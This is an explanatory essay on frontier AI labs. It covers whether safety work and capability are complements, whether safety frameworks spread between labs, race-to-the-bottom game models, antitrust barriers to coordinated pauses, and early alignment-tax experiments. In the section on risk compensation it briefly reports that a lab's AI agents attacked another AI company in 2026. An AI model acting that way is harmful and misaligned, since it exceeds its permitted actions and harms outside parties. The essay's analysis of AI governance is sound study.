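# Whether safety and capability advance together in frontier AI labs, and whether one lab's governance spreads to others

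## The two questions and what would answer them

Frontier labs are the companies that train the most capable general-purpose AI models. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind are the best known, and Meta, xAI and several Chinese firms compete with them. These companies sell access to their models and also do safety research, which aims to make AI systems behave as intended, resist misuse, or be easier to inspect and monitor. Capability means how well a model performs tasks, whatever their purpose.

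People who run these labs have made two claims about how caution and commerce fit together. The first is that safety research and capability help each other. OpenAI wrote in *Planning for AGI and beyond* that talking about the two separately is "a false dichotomy" and that its best safety work had come from working with its most capable models. People who disagree say that safety takes money or researchers' time, or that training a model to be careful makes it perform worse. The usual name for this is the alignment tax, or safety tax.

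The labs don't fit neatly on either side. In the same passage, OpenAI says it wants the ratio of safety progress to capability progress to rise, which makes sense only if the two can advance at different rates. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, describes a tax when he writes that his company has at many points given up revenue or large parts of its commercial lead to stay true to its mission (Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*).

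The other claim is that one lab's governance spreads to its rivals. Anthropic (2026), announcing version 3.0 of its safety policy, describes a "race to the top" in which companies have reason to strengthen their safeguards because others have done so. Amodei says this pressure comes through job candidates, customers and the press. The opposing view is a race to the bottom, in which each firm cuts its safety work for fear that a rival will cut first and get ahead. Amodei calls this race "very real" and offers the race to the top as a counterweight. Anthropic has also argued from it, warning in its policy document that if one developer paused while others continued, "the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace" (quoted in PC Gamer's *Anthropic ditches its defining safety promise to pause dangerous AI development*). Anthropic therefore recognizes both forces, and the dispute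 is over which is stronger, for which practices, and with what drawbacks.

The answer to one question does not settle the other. Safety work might pay for itself inside one lab while rivals fail to notice, or it might cost every lab money and spread anyway because a law requires it. The questions are still connected, because rivals will copy safety work out of self-interest if it makes a lab's products better, but will need outside pressure to adopt it if it costs them money.

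### Three meanings of "advance together"

In arguments about whether safety and capability advance together, "together" has at least three meanings. People often offer evidence for one meaning as evidence for another, and this is the weakest point in many of these arguments.

Sometimes the same work improves both safety and capability. OpenAI cites its move from the first GPT-3 to InstructGPT and ChatGPT as an early example of making models more aligned and steerable, and ChatGPT also became its best-known product. A capability gain from safety work is called a capability spillover. A lab can easily abuse this idea by presenting an ordinary capability gain as a safety gain, which critics call safetywashing.

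A stronger meaning comes from economics. Milgrom and Roberts (1994), in *Complementarities and Systems*, define activities as complements if doing more of one raises the return on doing more of the other. Substitutes are the opposite: more of one lowers the return on the other. Write V(s, c) for a lab's payoff when it does an amount s of safety work and an amount c of capability work. For smooth payoffs, the two are complements when

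∂²V/∂s∂c > 0

that is, when the gain from a little more safety work grows as capability work grows. (The formal definition admits zero as a boundary case.) The relation is symmetric, so if capability work makes safety work more valuable, safety work makes capability work more valuable too.

The condition also works for yes-or-no choices. Suppose a lab is deciding whether to start a safety programme and whether to expand its capability work, with these invented payoffs:

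| | No expansion | Expansion |
|---|---|---|
| No safety programme | 10 | 14 |
| Safety programme | 8 | 15 |

Without the expansion, the safety programme lowers the payoff by 2. With the expansion, it raises the payoff by 1. The expansion therefore raises the return on the safety programme by 3, so the two activities are complements. The programme likewise raises the return on expansion by 3, from 4 to 7.

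If the 15 were 13, the programme would lose 2 without the expansion and 1 with it. The activities would still be complements, but a lab that cares only about this payoff would never start the programme. So a safety tax can coexist with complementarity. Two activities can also both be profitable and yet be substitutes. If the payoffs are 10 for neither activity, 14 for either one alone and 16 for both, each adds 4 alone but only 2 on top of the other. "Safety is good for business" and "safety and capability are complements" are therefore different claims. The sign of the condition can also depend on whether V is the lab's payoff or the public's, because work that raises a lab's revenue may do little to reduce the public's risk.

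The loosest meaning is that both go up over time. Milgrom and Roberts show that complements tend to move together when circumstances change, and it is tempting to run the argument backwards. Take a lab with the payoff

V = as + ac − ½s² − ½c² − ½sc

where a stands for how much money and attention AI attracts. The cross-derivative is −½, so safety and capability are substitutes by construction. The lab's best choice is s = c = 2a/3. If a doubles from 3 to 6, safety work goes from 2 to 4 and so does capability work. A chart of this lab's spending would show two lines climbing in perfect step, although each activity makes the other less worthwhile.

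Athey and Stern (1998), in *An Empirical Framework for Testing Theories About Complimentarity in Organizational Design*, analyze the general problem. Firms differ in costs and returns that researchers cannot observe. When the unobserved returns on two practices are correlated, standard tests for complementarity can give wrong results. Different tests can also err in similar ways, so agreement among them is weak evidence. Their remedy requires an observable factor that shifts firms' choices but is uncorrelated with the unobserved returns.

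*Complementarities in Innovation Policy* (Mohnen and Röller, 2001) distinguishes two ways of testing for complementarity: checking whether the choices are correlated, and estimating the payoff directly. It uses the direct method, with European data on obstacles to innovation. Labs keep most of the relevant payoffs private, but an outsider could apply the same safety method to weaker and stronger models and see whether it helps the stronger ones more. Adding safety training to a single model and measuring the change in its test scores is also useful, but this shows whether the training lowers scores (a tax) or raises them (a spillover), not the cross-derivative.

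### What a frontier safety framework contains

Much of the evidence on whether governance spreads concerns one kind of document, the frontier safety framework. In it, according to Zhang, Kodama and colleagues' *Frontier Safety Policies for AI Emergency Preparedness in China* (2026), developers commit in advance to safety measures that apply if a model crosses a threshold of dangerous capability. Anthropic published the first, its Responsible Scaling Policy (RSP), in September 2023. *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025), a survey by METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, reproduces one of Anthropic's thresholds, the ability to significantly help people with basic technical training make and use chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. If a model reaches a threshold, the company has committed to stronger safeguards, such as tighter security around the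 model's weights (the learned numbers that a thief could copy and run) and limits on what users can get out of the model. OpenAI has two levels. At "High" the safeguards must be in place before release, and at "Critical" they must also be in place during development. The company mostly decides for itself whether a model has crossed a threshold. At OpenAI an internal group, the SAG, approves the threat models behind the thresholds, and where Anthropic's policy requires outside review of its risk reports, Anthropic picks the reviewers. The decision can be hard even in good faith. Anthropic found that some models had clearly approached a threshold, but it could not tell from its tests whether they had passed it.

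### Four stages of spread

Governance diffusion is the spread of a rule, policy or oversight body from one organisation to others. A firm can adopt a rival's practice to very different degrees, and a headline that a company has "adopted" something usually refers to the shallowest form, publishing a policy. METR counted twelve companies that had published one by December 2025.

Matching the content of another lab's policy is a higher bar than publishing the same kind of document. METR found capability thresholds in nine of the twelve policies and conditions for halting development in eight. Cohere's framework deals mostly with risks such as malware, insecure code and discriminatory outputs, so it has little of the substance of Anthropic's policy. Even a policy copied faithfully may not work. Milgrom and Roberts argue that foreign firms that borrowed single elements of Japanese management often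 failed because each element had depended on the others. A capability threshold would probably fail for the same reason at a firm where nobody could run the tests.

The firm then has to keep the policy by running the tests and applying the safeguards. Organisational sociologists call failure to do this decoupling. In *Isomorphism, Diffusion and Decoupling*, Boxenbaum and Jonsson (2017) explain that organisations decouple when they yield superficially to outside pressure and adopt new structures without necessarily carrying out the related practices. In the AI case, this is adoption in form. Boxenbaum and Jonsson add that organisations that decouple do their best to avoid close inspection, so a lack of visible violations is weak evidence of compliance where outsiders have little access.

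The deepest stage is keeping the policy when doing so hurts the company. Anthropic kept a promise when it put its ASL-3 safeguards (the stricter of the two sets it had defined in detail) into effect in May 2025, which it says it did at reasonable cost. It also says that the safeguards it once sketched for more capable models might be impossible without collective action. Williams and Freund, in *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, note that the older policy had included a commitment to pause. When Anthropic dropped that commitment in February 2026, its chief science officer Jared Kaplan told Time, in remarks that PC Gamer quotes, that unilateral commitments made little sense "if competitors are blazing ahead". We cannot know in advance whether a firm that has never faced such a choice would keep its promise.

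How much diffusion a researcher finds depends heavily on which stage they measure. Boxenbaum and Jonsson describe a study by Ashworth, Boyne and Delbridge of British public organisations. The organisations had become highly similar in their compliance with outside pressure, but had converged much less on a common practice.

### Three routes, and the trouble with resemblance

DiMaggio and Powell (2000), in *The iron cage revisited*, a reprint of their 1983 article, name three processes that make organisations in the same field come to look alike: mimetic (imitation), normative (professional norms) and coercive. Boxenbaum and Jonsson explain that imitation comes mainly from uncertainty, when an organisation that does not know what to do follows a peer that looks successful. Professional norms spread when people with similar training carry the same idea of proper conduct into different workplaces.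 Coercion includes demands from the state and from anyone else the organisation depends on, such as a customer who will buy only from certified suppliers.

One organisation can be under all three pressures at once. Stanford GSB's *Unlocking the “Iron Cage” of Corporate Conformity* recounts how DiMaggio and Powell watched consultants at WNET, New York's public television station, after the Reagan administration cut the government funding it relied on. WNET had to avoid upsetting its critics in Washington, and it was also subject to the imitation and professional norms that make organisations alike as staff move between them.

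Each route has a plausible example among AI labs. Anthropic claims something like imitation when it says its RSP encouraged OpenAI and Google DeepMind to adopt broadly similar frameworks within a few months. Researchers who move between labs could carry norms with them. Coercion can now come from law. Zhang and colleagues describe California's Senate Bill 53, which has required large frontier developers to publish a framework and follow it since January 2026, and New York has passed a similar law. The European Union's Code of Practice is voluntary, but a company that declines to sign must show by other means that it meets the binding rules behind the code. The race to the top is harder to classify. A lab that matches a rival's practice because both want the same scarce engineers may not admire the rival at all, and is closer to the supplier who needs a certificate.

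Two similar policies may also come from a common source, without either influencing the other. METR says that it introduced the idea of these policies in 2023, so firms that drew on its work would have similar policies even if none had read a competitor's. Governments have been another common source. At the AI Seoul Summit in May 2024, sixteen companies agreed to publish such policies. In December 2024, according to Zhang and colleagues, seventeen Chinese firms signed a common set of safety commitments under a state-backed industry alliance. Similar documents would probably follow either event even if no firm copied another.

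Statisticians who study social networks face the same problem. *Challenges to estimating contagion effects from observational data* (2017) gives the example of two students who become friends because both were recently injured, and whose injuries also change their weight. An observer who saw only the friendship and the weight might conclude that one student had influenced the other. The paper also discusses shared surroundings, where connected people are exposed to the same outside cause, which is closer to the case of a common adviser or a government request. In *Homophily and Contagion Are Generically Confounded in Observational Social Network Studies*, Shalizi and Thomas (2010) show that influence, the tendency of like to associate with like, and the effects of each individual's own traits generally cannot be told apart without strong assumptions.

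Publication dates are limited evidence that one firm copied another, because the same outside pressure can reach firms at different times and the firm with more policy staff will publish first. Better evidence would be a rival reproducing an unusual feature that no adviser or government had asked for, or people inside the rival firm saying whose document they worked from.

### What each kind of evidence can show

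| Kind of evidence | What it can show | What it cannot show |
|---|---|---|
| Formal models | Under which assumptions rivalry raises or lowers safety effort | Whether real labs meet those assumptions |
| Training experiments | What a particular safety method costs or adds on a particular model | Whether a lab's whole safety programme pays for itself |
| Comparisons across models | Whether models with better safety scores also have better capability scores | Which causes which, since money and scale can raise both |
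| The labs' own record | Cases in which safety work fed a product or held one back | How typical the cases are, since labs choose what to publish |
| Adoption dates | Who published first, and what happened in between | Whether later firms copied or answered the same prompt |
| Scored policy texts | How closely the written promises match | Whether firms keep them |
| Policy revisions | Which promises gave way, and the reasons the firm gave | What the firm would have done without competitors |
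| One pledge followed from firm to firm | Who responded to whom, in what order, and with what action | Whether other, costlier pledges would travel the same way |
| Studies of other industries | How similar practices fared over years or decades, and what kept them in force | Whether AI labs are enough like those industries |

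## Models of competition between labs

Game theorists study rivalry by giving each player a few choices and a payoff for every combination. They look for a Nash equilibrium, a set of choices in which no player could do better by changing only its own. A race to the bottom is an equilibrium in which every player is worse off than if all had been careful. Whether a model has such an equilibrium depends on the modeller's assumptions.

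### Cutting safety to finish first

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) models n teams racing to build the first powerful AI. Each team has a capability c, drawn at random between 0 and µ, and chooses a safety level s between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (complete precautions). The team with the highest score, c − s, wins. The winner's AI then works with probability s and causes a disaster with probability 1 − s. A team gets 1 if its own AI works, 0 if there is a disaster, and 1 − e if a rival's AI works. Enmity, e, is 0 when a team does not care who wins and 1 when a rival's success is as bad as a disaster.

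In the simplest case no team knows anyone's capability, including its own. Suppose every team chooses the same s, and one of them trims its safety by a tiny amount ε. Its chance of winning rises by ε/µ. Winning instead of letting a rival win is worth s − s(1 − e), or se, so the trim gains the team εse/µ. But the team had a 1/n chance of winning anyway, and in that case its AI is now slightly more dangerous, which costs it ε/n. Trimming stops paying when the gain equals the cost:

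s = µ/(en), or s = 1 if µ is at least en.

More teams mean less safety, because each team is less likely to win and so has less to lose by taking risks. More enmity between teams also lowers safety. A larger µ raises safety because it widens the gaps in capability between teams, so cutting safety rarely changes who wins.

When all capabilities are public, only the gap Δ between the top two teams matters. To overtake a leader with safety s, the second team must drop to s − Δ, which is also its expected payoff if it wins. Staying behind pays s(1 − e). The second team is indifferent when s = Δ/e, so a leader with a close rival can afford almost no precautions. There is also a middle case, in which each team knows only its own capability. The formulas for the three cases give these chances of disaster:

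| | Nobody's capability known | Only one's own known | Everyone's known |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two teams, µ = 1, e = 1 | 50% | 67% | 67% |
| Two teams, µ = 1, e = 0.5 | 0% | 56% | 42% |
| Two teams, µ = 2, e = 1 | 0% | 33% | 42% |
| Five teams, µ = 2, e = 1 | 60% | 67% | 67% |

In every row, risk is lowest when teams don't know anyone's capability, including their own, a result that surprised Armstrong and colleagues. Adding teams usually raises the risk, but it can lower it when each team knows only its own capability. In that case only weak teams skimp on safety, and a weak team seldom wins a crowded race. With e = 0.5 and µ = 4, going from two teams to five lowers the risk from 4.7% to 4.0%.

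The finding on information is the least robust of these. Emery-Xu, Park and Trager (2023), in *Uncertainty, information, and risk in international technology races*, find that revealing capabilities has two opposing effects on risk, because rivals may discover that they are close together or far apart. They also find that races are usually more dangerous when a small lead greatly increases the chance of winning. Armstrong and colleagues assume the extreme case, in which any lead, however small, guarantees victory.

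Models also differ on who takes the risks. In the public-information case above, the danger comes from a leader with a close rival. *Safety Not Guaranteed* (Stafford, Trager and Dafoe, 2022) studies states and finds that a laggard holds back from a risky technology until it catches up, provided that the rivals are only moderately hostile or the laggard is not very capable. *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026) reports an experiment that points the other way. In its two-player game, a safe move costs 1 and advances a player one step, while an unsafe move advances it 1.5 steps. The final prize is 100. Over an average game of nine rounds, a player who always moves unsafely advances 13.5 steps, compared with 9 for one who always moves safely. This gives players a strong incentive to move unsafely, and nobody knows whether real labs face one as large.

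The most important assumption in *Racing to the Precipice* is that a team's score equals its capability minus its safety level, c − s. This sets a fixed alignment tax of one unit of speed for each unit of safety. If safety work also made AI models more capable, it would help a team win the same race. Researchers can measure the alignment tax for particular training methods.

The value of finishing first is harder to determine. Askell, Brundage and Hadfield point out in *The Role of Cooperation in Responsible AI Development* (2019) that late entrants often do better than pioneers, since they can use the pioneers' research and wait for clearer rules. AI development may also be a continuing contest to stay ahead, with no finish line. *To regulate or not* (2019) treats the number of development rounds before the finish as a variable, to distinguish near victories from distant ones. An outsider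 could measure how many months a lab's lead lasts and how much revenue comes with it.

Enmity is the hardest to observe, though companies' behaviour gives hints. OpenAI promises in its charter to stop competing with, and start assisting, a safety-conscious project that comes close to building general AI before it does. This amounts to saying that its enmity, e, towards a careful rival is near 0. In 2025, OpenAI and Anthropic ran their own safety tests on each other's public models. The companies gave up little in either case, so these are weak evidence of low enmity.

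### When cheaper safety leaves the risk where it was

*Safety-Performance Tradeoff Model Web App* (Trager, Bova and colleagues, 2022) presents a model in which a safety breakthrough available to every lab may not reduce risk. *Announcing the SPT Model Web App for AI Governance*, from Modeling Cooperation, which built the tool with Trager, explains why. Each level of safety limits the performance a firm can reach, and accepting more risk raises that limit. A safety breakthrough lowers the risk at any given performance, but firms then choose their performance again. If they use the breakthrough to increase performance, they lose some of the safety benefit. This is risk compensation, as when drivers go faster because they are wearing seatbelts. Competition makes it worse, since a firm that keeps the full safety gain may lose to one that trades some of it for performance.

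An invented example with similar ingredients shows how the whole benefit can vanish. Two labs each choose a performance level p. A lab's risk of disaster is tp, where t is the danger that comes with each unit of performance. Its chance of winning is its share of the two labs' total performance. A safe win pays 1 and everything else pays 0, so lab 1's expected payoff is

p₁/(p₁ + p₂) × (1 − tp₁).

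In equilibrium both labs choose performance p = 1/(3t), where t is the danger per unit of performance. The winner's risk is therefore tp = 1/3, whatever the value of t. If researchers halve t, both labs double their performance and the risk stays at a third.

Now suppose that no lab can get beyond p = 10. At t = 0.1 the labs choose 3.3, and at t = 0.05 they choose 6.7, and the risk is the same in both cases. Once t falls below 1/30, they stay at p = 10 and can't use further safety gains to go faster, so the risk falls to 20% at t = 0.02 and 10% at t = 0.01.

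Modeling Cooperation concludes from this sort of ceiling that small safety improvements help most when labs are reckless and already running as fast as they can. When labs are somewhat careful, and so have room to speed up, only large improvements are sure to help. A safety improvement can raise the total risk, but only if it works equally at all levels of performance and the model uses a particular formula to determine the winner. The group thinks this is very unlikely in practice.

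In the two-lab example, cheaper safety raises the return on performance, so safety and performance are complements in Milgrom and Roberts's sense. Better safety methods lead to better products but leave the public's exposure to risk unchanged. Evidence that safety research improves products is therefore not enough to show that it lowers the risk.

*Notes on risk compensation* suggests a possible real case. Reinforcement learning from human feedback, in which people's ratings of a model's answers steer its training, may have made some labs comfortable releasing more capable models than they otherwise would have. This is a conjecture, and testing it would take internal records of which releases a lab would have held back. However, frontier safety frameworks do include a written version of this trade-off, allowing a lab to go ahead with a more dangerous model once it has stronger safeguards.

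Whether labs are at the ceiling is partly observable. *AI Pacing Agreements*, a briefing by the law firm Holland & Knight, reports that OpenAI paused reinforcement learning training and slowed its wider development after its agents attacked the AI company Hugging Face in July 2026. A lab that has slowed down is below its maximum speed, where small safety gains do the least good in this model. The model also leaves out the chance that a safety insight raises the ceiling. Modeling Cooperation expects some risk compensation in that case, though less than among labs far below the ceiling.

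*Industrial Policy for Advanced AI* (Jensen, Emery-Xu and Trager, 2023) includes the price of computing power in its model of competition. Firms split their spending between safety and performance, and the paper solves for the equilibrium numerically at chosen parameter values, so its results are established only for those values. The model still suggests a test. If compute prices jumped for reasons unrelated to AI, such as a factory accident, every lab's choices would shift. Researchers could then see whether labs cut safety or capability spending first, provided the labs published how they divided their spending.

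### A payoff table for two labs

Askell and colleagues, all at OpenAI when they wrote, ask when firms can escape a race to the bottom. They call it a collective action problem: all the firms would be better off if all were careful, yet each expects to gain by cutting corners. These invented payoffs have that shape, with lab A's payoff first in each cell:

| | Lab B is careful | Lab B cuts safety |
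|---|---|---|
| **Lab A is careful** | 10, 10 | 2, 12 |
| **Lab A cuts safety** | 12, 2 | 6, 6 |

If lab B is careful, lab A gets 12 by cutting corners and 10 by being careful. If B cuts corners, A gets 6 by cutting corners and 2 by being careful. A does better by cutting corners in either case, and B faces the same choice. This is a Prisoner's Dilemma, in which both labs cut corners and get 6 each, though they would have got 10 each if both had been careful.

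Askell and colleagues write the general condition for cooperating as an inequality. Let p be the probability, in A's estimation, that B will be careful. Call A's payoffs a (both careful), b (only A careful), c (only A cuts) and d (both cut). Then A should be careful when

p·a + (1 − p)·b > p·c + (1 − p)·d.

Each of their five conditions changes one term in the inequality. Cooperation becomes more attractive with more trust (a higher p), a larger shared gain from caution (a higher a), a smaller loss from being careful alone (a higher b), a smaller gain from cheating (a lower c), and a worse outcome when everyone cheats (a lower d). With the numbers in the table, the inequality holds only if p is greater than 2. Since p is a probability and can't exceed 1, more trust alone wouldn't make cooperation the better choice for these labs.

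Now add a premium. Suppose customers and recruits prefer the safer lab, and when one lab cuts safety while the other is careful, business worth m moves from the first to the second:

| | Lab B is careful | Lab B cuts safety |
|---|---|---|
| **Lab A is careful** | 10, 10 | 2 + m, 12 − m |
| **Lab A cuts safety** | 12 − m, 2 + m | 6, 6 |

If B is careful, A does better by being careful too when 10 > 12 − m, which means when the premium m is above 2. The game is then no longer a Prisoner's Dilemma, because neither lab gains by cutting corners against a careful rival. Both labs cutting corners remains an equilibrium until m reaches 4, where 2 + m equals 6. Between 2 and 4, each lab's best choice depends on whether it trusts the other to be careful. It will be careful if it thinks the probability p that its rival will be careful is above (4 − m)/2. At a premium of 3, this means it must think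 its rival is more likely than not to be careful. Above 4, being careful is the better choice whatever the rival does.

In general, the two thresholds are c − a, the gain from cutting safety when the rival is careful, and d − b, the loss from being careful alone. A fine on cutting safety has the same thresholds and doesn't depend on customers noticing anything.

The result depends on whether the safer lab takes its premium, m, from its rival or earns it from new customers. If the money comes from new customers, the careless lab loses nothing. Its payoff against a careful rival returns from 12 − m to 12, so cutting safety is always the better response to a careful rival. When m is above 4, one lab is careful and the other cuts safety, and neither has a reason to change, even though the careful lab has a profitable niche. A race to the top requires labs to lose business, staff or reputation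 when they fall behind on safety.

Mark Zuckerberg, Meta's chief executive, argues that labs have a strong incentive to correct their models because consumers will never buy a dangerous product, according to Clubic's *Les géants de l'IA veulent ralentir*. Askell and colleagues are more doubtful, because buyers can't easily judge how safe a complex model is and many of the people it could hurt are not buyers. They think other industries avoid racing to the bottom mainly because regulation, liability and the market make unsafe products expensive for the companies that sell them.

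Researchers could measure parts of m by comparing how many customers leave a lab after a safety failure, or how much more a lab with a poor safety reputation must pay to hire the same engineer. The other payoffs are much harder to estimate because they depend on what would have happened if a rival had behaved differently.

*The AI Race Is Not a Prisoner's Dilemma* disputes the starting table, arguing that AI development lacks the payoff order that defines the dilemma. This matters in practice because labs in a true dilemma need someone to change their payoffs, while labs in the trust range mostly need a credible signal that the others will be careful. Repetition also helps, since labs compete again with every generation of models and can punish a rival that cheats. But they must be able to tell that it has cheated, and an agreement to "develop responsibly" may be too vague for that.

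### When a disaster hurts everyone

The invented table leaves out catastrophe, which is central to the model in *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues, 2026). The preprint has not been peer reviewed. It comes mainly from KU Leuven and the Future of Life Institute, the organisation behind a 2025 statement calling for a prohibition on superintelligence. The model's players are two states, so its results need adjusting before they apply to labs.

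Each state either races or pauses. If a racing state wins, there is a 15% chance of catastrophe for both sides. If a pausing state wins, there is none. Four parameters describe the situation:

- Δ, the capability gap between the frontrunner and the laggard;
- W, the winner's advantage, from 0 (losing safely is as good as winning) to 1 (the loser gets nothing);
- C, the cost of an uncontrolled system, measured against a safe win worth 1;
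- σ, uncertainty about the technology, which makes the better-placed side less sure of winning.

A state pauses alongside a pausing rival when the catastrophe is costly enough:

C ≥ (W/0.15) × (1 − e^(−0.15/σ)) × (1 − P) − 1

Here e is the mathematical constant, and P is the state's chance of winning when both make the same choice. A second, usually higher threshold applies when the rival is racing. The two thresholds for each state produce four outcomes, which Roussel and colleagues call worlds:

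| World | What happens | When |
|---|---|---|
| Safe Harmony | Both pause | C is very high |
| Preemption | Both race | C is low compared with the winner's advantage, especially when the sides are close |
| Trust | Both pause or both race, depending on what each expects | C lies between the thresholds |
| Subversion | The frontrunner pauses and the laggard races | The gap is wide and C is moderate |

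For two equally capable states with W = 1 and σ = 0.1, the formulas give Preemption when C is below about 1.6, Trust when C is between 1.6 and 8.9, and Safe Harmony when C is higher. Doubling σ lowers the thresholds to 0.8 and 2.2, because neither side can be confident that a sprint would win. Lowering W to 0.7 while keeping σ at 0.1 lowers them to 0.8 and 5.9. Subversion occurs only when one state is more capable than the other; with W = 1, σ = 0.1 and a capability gap of Δ = 0.2, it occurs when C is between about 1.4 and 3.6.

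A joint pause between equally matched states would therefore be stable if a catastrophe were at least twice as bad as victory is good. The "pause" in this model is closer to careful development than to a ban, because when both states pause, one of them still wins the prize safely. The 15% comes from surveys of AI researchers, and Roussel and colleagues acknowledge that such figures are very uncertain. They also expect that adding more players would narrow the conditions under which a pause is stable.

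C needs the largest adjustment for labs. A state that counts its citizens' lives can put C far above 9, but a company can't lose more than everything it owns, and Askell and colleagues warn that firms may give too little weight to catastrophes for that reason. Considered only as a business, a lab could have a C small enough for Preemption even where a government's C would justify a pause. The people who run labs care about more than profit, and staff can leave or protest, but both effects are hard to quantify.

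*A Pigouvian Matchmaker Mechanism for De-escalating the AGI Race* (2026) describes a 2025 model by Tan with a more pessimistic result. Two players decide when to launch a technology whose value fluctuates over time. The leader and the follower bear the same expected loss from a misaligned system, so the loss cancels when a player compares going first with going second, and fear of disaster doesn't delay the launch. If the loss is large enough, both players race within a range of the technology's values, called the "Suicide Region", even though the expected result is negative. The 2026 paper proposes a voluntary scheme, funded from the race's profits, that would speed up safety learning until this region disappears.

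The two models differ on whether one player's caution changes the outcome. In the model of Roussel and colleagues, a player that pauses may win, and then there is no catastrophe. In Tan's model, the danger arrives whoever goes first. A lab that says it must be at the frontier to make AI safe is relying on the first view, and Anthropic's argument that a lone pause would let the least careful developers set the pace is closer to the second. Comparing how the leading AI systems behave could help decide between the two views. If one lab's systems cause far fewer serious incidents at equal capability, it matters which lab wins.

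### Why competition law may stand in the way

The natural remedy for a dilemma or a trust problem is an agreement to be careful together, but American antitrust law makes that risky. Section 1 of the Sherman Act prohibits agreements between companies in restraint of trade. Felstead (2025), in *Enabling Frontier Lab Collaboration to Mitigate AI Safety Risks*, explains that courts judge most agreements between competitors under the "rule of reason", which balances the benefits to competition against the harms. But they normally treat price fixing, dividing up markets and restricting output as illegal per se, without weighing any benefits. A promise to delay new models looks a lot like a restriction on output.

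Felstead goes through four versions of a coordinated pause that the researchers Alaga and Schuett had proposed:

- A lab that pauses on its own, with no understanding between rivals, raises little concern, because there is no agreement.
- A contract in which labs promise to pause when a model fails a danger test carries a considerable risk of per se illegality.
- If each lab instead signs separately with the same auditor, and promises to pause when any lab's model fails, a court might still see a joint restraint. An independent auditor and objective tests would improve the labs' chances of getting the rule of reason.
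- A pause that the law requires is no violation.

Even OpenAI's charter promise could be a problem, since assisting a rival would presumably need the rival's consent.

Most safety cooperation between labs is probably legal already. Felstead expects joint testing and the sharing of incident reports to survive an antitrust challenge, and thinks the main harm comes from legal uncertainty, which may discourage labs from trying. Congress could amend the National Cooperative Research and Production Act, under which courts judge joint research projects by the rule of reason and damages can be limited to the actual loss instead of three times that amount. The act excludes agreements that restrict the marketing or distribution of products, so Felstead suggests a narrow exception for temporary, reviewable pauses tied to specific dangers. Congress could also copy a 2015 law that provides an antitrust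 exemption for sharing information about cybersecurity threats. Government agencies could publish guidance without a vote in Congress.

In September 2026, Dario Amodei called for slower AI development and a "narrow waiver for certain kinds of safety conversations". The Indian Express' *US FTC chair suspicious of calls for AI antitrust exemptions* reports that Andrew Ferguson, chairman of the Federal Trade Commission, said "everyone should be deeply suspicious" of companies that ask for new regulation and an antitrust exemption at once, because the combination could shut out challengers. Aidan Gomez, co-founder of the smaller lab Cohere, made a similar complaint. OpenAI's chief lobbyist said that his company was already discussing safety with Anthropic and Google and saw no need for a waiver to do so. Koenig (2026), in *Trump Admin Calls AI Giants' Exemption Bid 'Moat-Digging'*, describes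 a request for a broader exemption that would allow a coordinated slowdown. Hanley and Rao (2026), in *How to Govern the Pacing of the AI Frontier*, call the industry's request "a ruse" and propose a different structure for safety talks.

Part of this dispute concerns the difference between working together on safety and agreeing to slow development. Mondaq's *AI Safety Collaboration And Antitrust* quotes Jonathan Kanter, a former head of the Justice Department's antitrust division, as saying the law doesn't prohibit legitimate work on safety and security. The division's current head offered to meet any lab with a concern, and the department was reportedly considering new guidance. But the 2014 policy statement that officials point to covers technical information about cyber threats. It doesn't settle whether rivals may agree on the pace of development or the timing of releases, and specialists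 disagree about that. Clubic cites a former antitrust policy director at the Justice Department who argues that an agreement to prevent a catastrophe increases output overall. In the same article, John Bergmayer of the advocacy group Public Knowledge says the labs should have talked about writing safety protocols together and let slower releases follow from that.

Friendly officials can't remove the antitrust risk, because private parties can also sue. By 21 September, a lawsuit had accused Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google of illegally coordinating a slowdown, possibly harming paying subscribers, according to Scripps News' *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement* (2026). In November, the U.S. Chamber of Commerce was still asking contributors to its *AI & Antitrust* (2026) whether such an agreement counts as ordinary safety cooperation or needs special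 protection.

Competition law can also protect a race to the top. According to Clubic, the European Commission fined carmakers about a billion dollars after they worked together on technology to reduce emissions and then agreed not to do better than the legal standard. A safety agreement between AI labs could go wrong in the same way if it set a common safety level and discouraged labs from exceeding it. No lab could then win customers by being safer than its rivals, and the premium in the payoff table would disappear.

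## Experiments on what safety training costs in capability

*Racing to the Precipice* assumes a fixed alignment tax. Researchers measure the tax in real models by testing each model's capability before and after safety training.

A language model first learns to predict the next piece of text in a huge collection of writing. This stage, called pretraining, gives the model most of its knowledge but doesn't make it good at doing what a user asks. Developers then fine-tune the model, which means training it further on a much smaller set of examples chosen to change how it behaves. In supervised fine-tuning, the simplest kind, the model learns to imitate examples of good answers. Fine-tuning usually adjusts the same weights as pretraining, so training a model to refuse dangerous requests can also make it worse at algebra.

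### Early results, 2021 to 2023

In *A General Language Assistant as a Laboratory for Alignment* (2021), Askell, Bai and colleagues at Anthropic tested whether a very light alignment method reduced models' capability. Before each task, they inserted a prompt of 14 invented conversations in which an assistant is always polite, helpful and accurate. On two tests of writing Python code, small models did significantly worse with this prompt, but models with 13 billion and 52 billion parameters did better. On Lambada, a word-prediction test, the prompt lowered scores slightly at every model size, though changing the test's formatting affected scores much more. Training the prompted behaviour into the models' weights also lowered Lambada scores slightly. Askell and colleagues warned that more intensive methods might reduce capability more.

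OpenAI tried one on GPT-3. Ouyang, Wu and colleagues (2022), in *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback*, used reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), which has three steps:

1. About 40 contractors wrote examples of good answers, and the team fine-tuned GPT-3 to imitate them.
2. The contractors ranked different answers to the same request, and the team trained a second model, called a reward model, to predict their preferences.
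3. The fine-tuned GPT-3 answered new requests, the reward model scored the answers, and an algorithm adjusted GPT-3's weights to earn higher scores.

The contractors preferred answers from the resulting model, InstructGPT, to those from a GPT-3 model of the same size 85% of the time. They also preferred a version of InstructGPT with 1.3 billion parameters to the original GPT-3 with 175 billion. When a task required the model to use only the text supplied, InstructGPT made things up 21% of the time, compared with 41% for GPT-3. The final training run for the largest InstructGPT used less than 2% of the computation used to train GPT-3.

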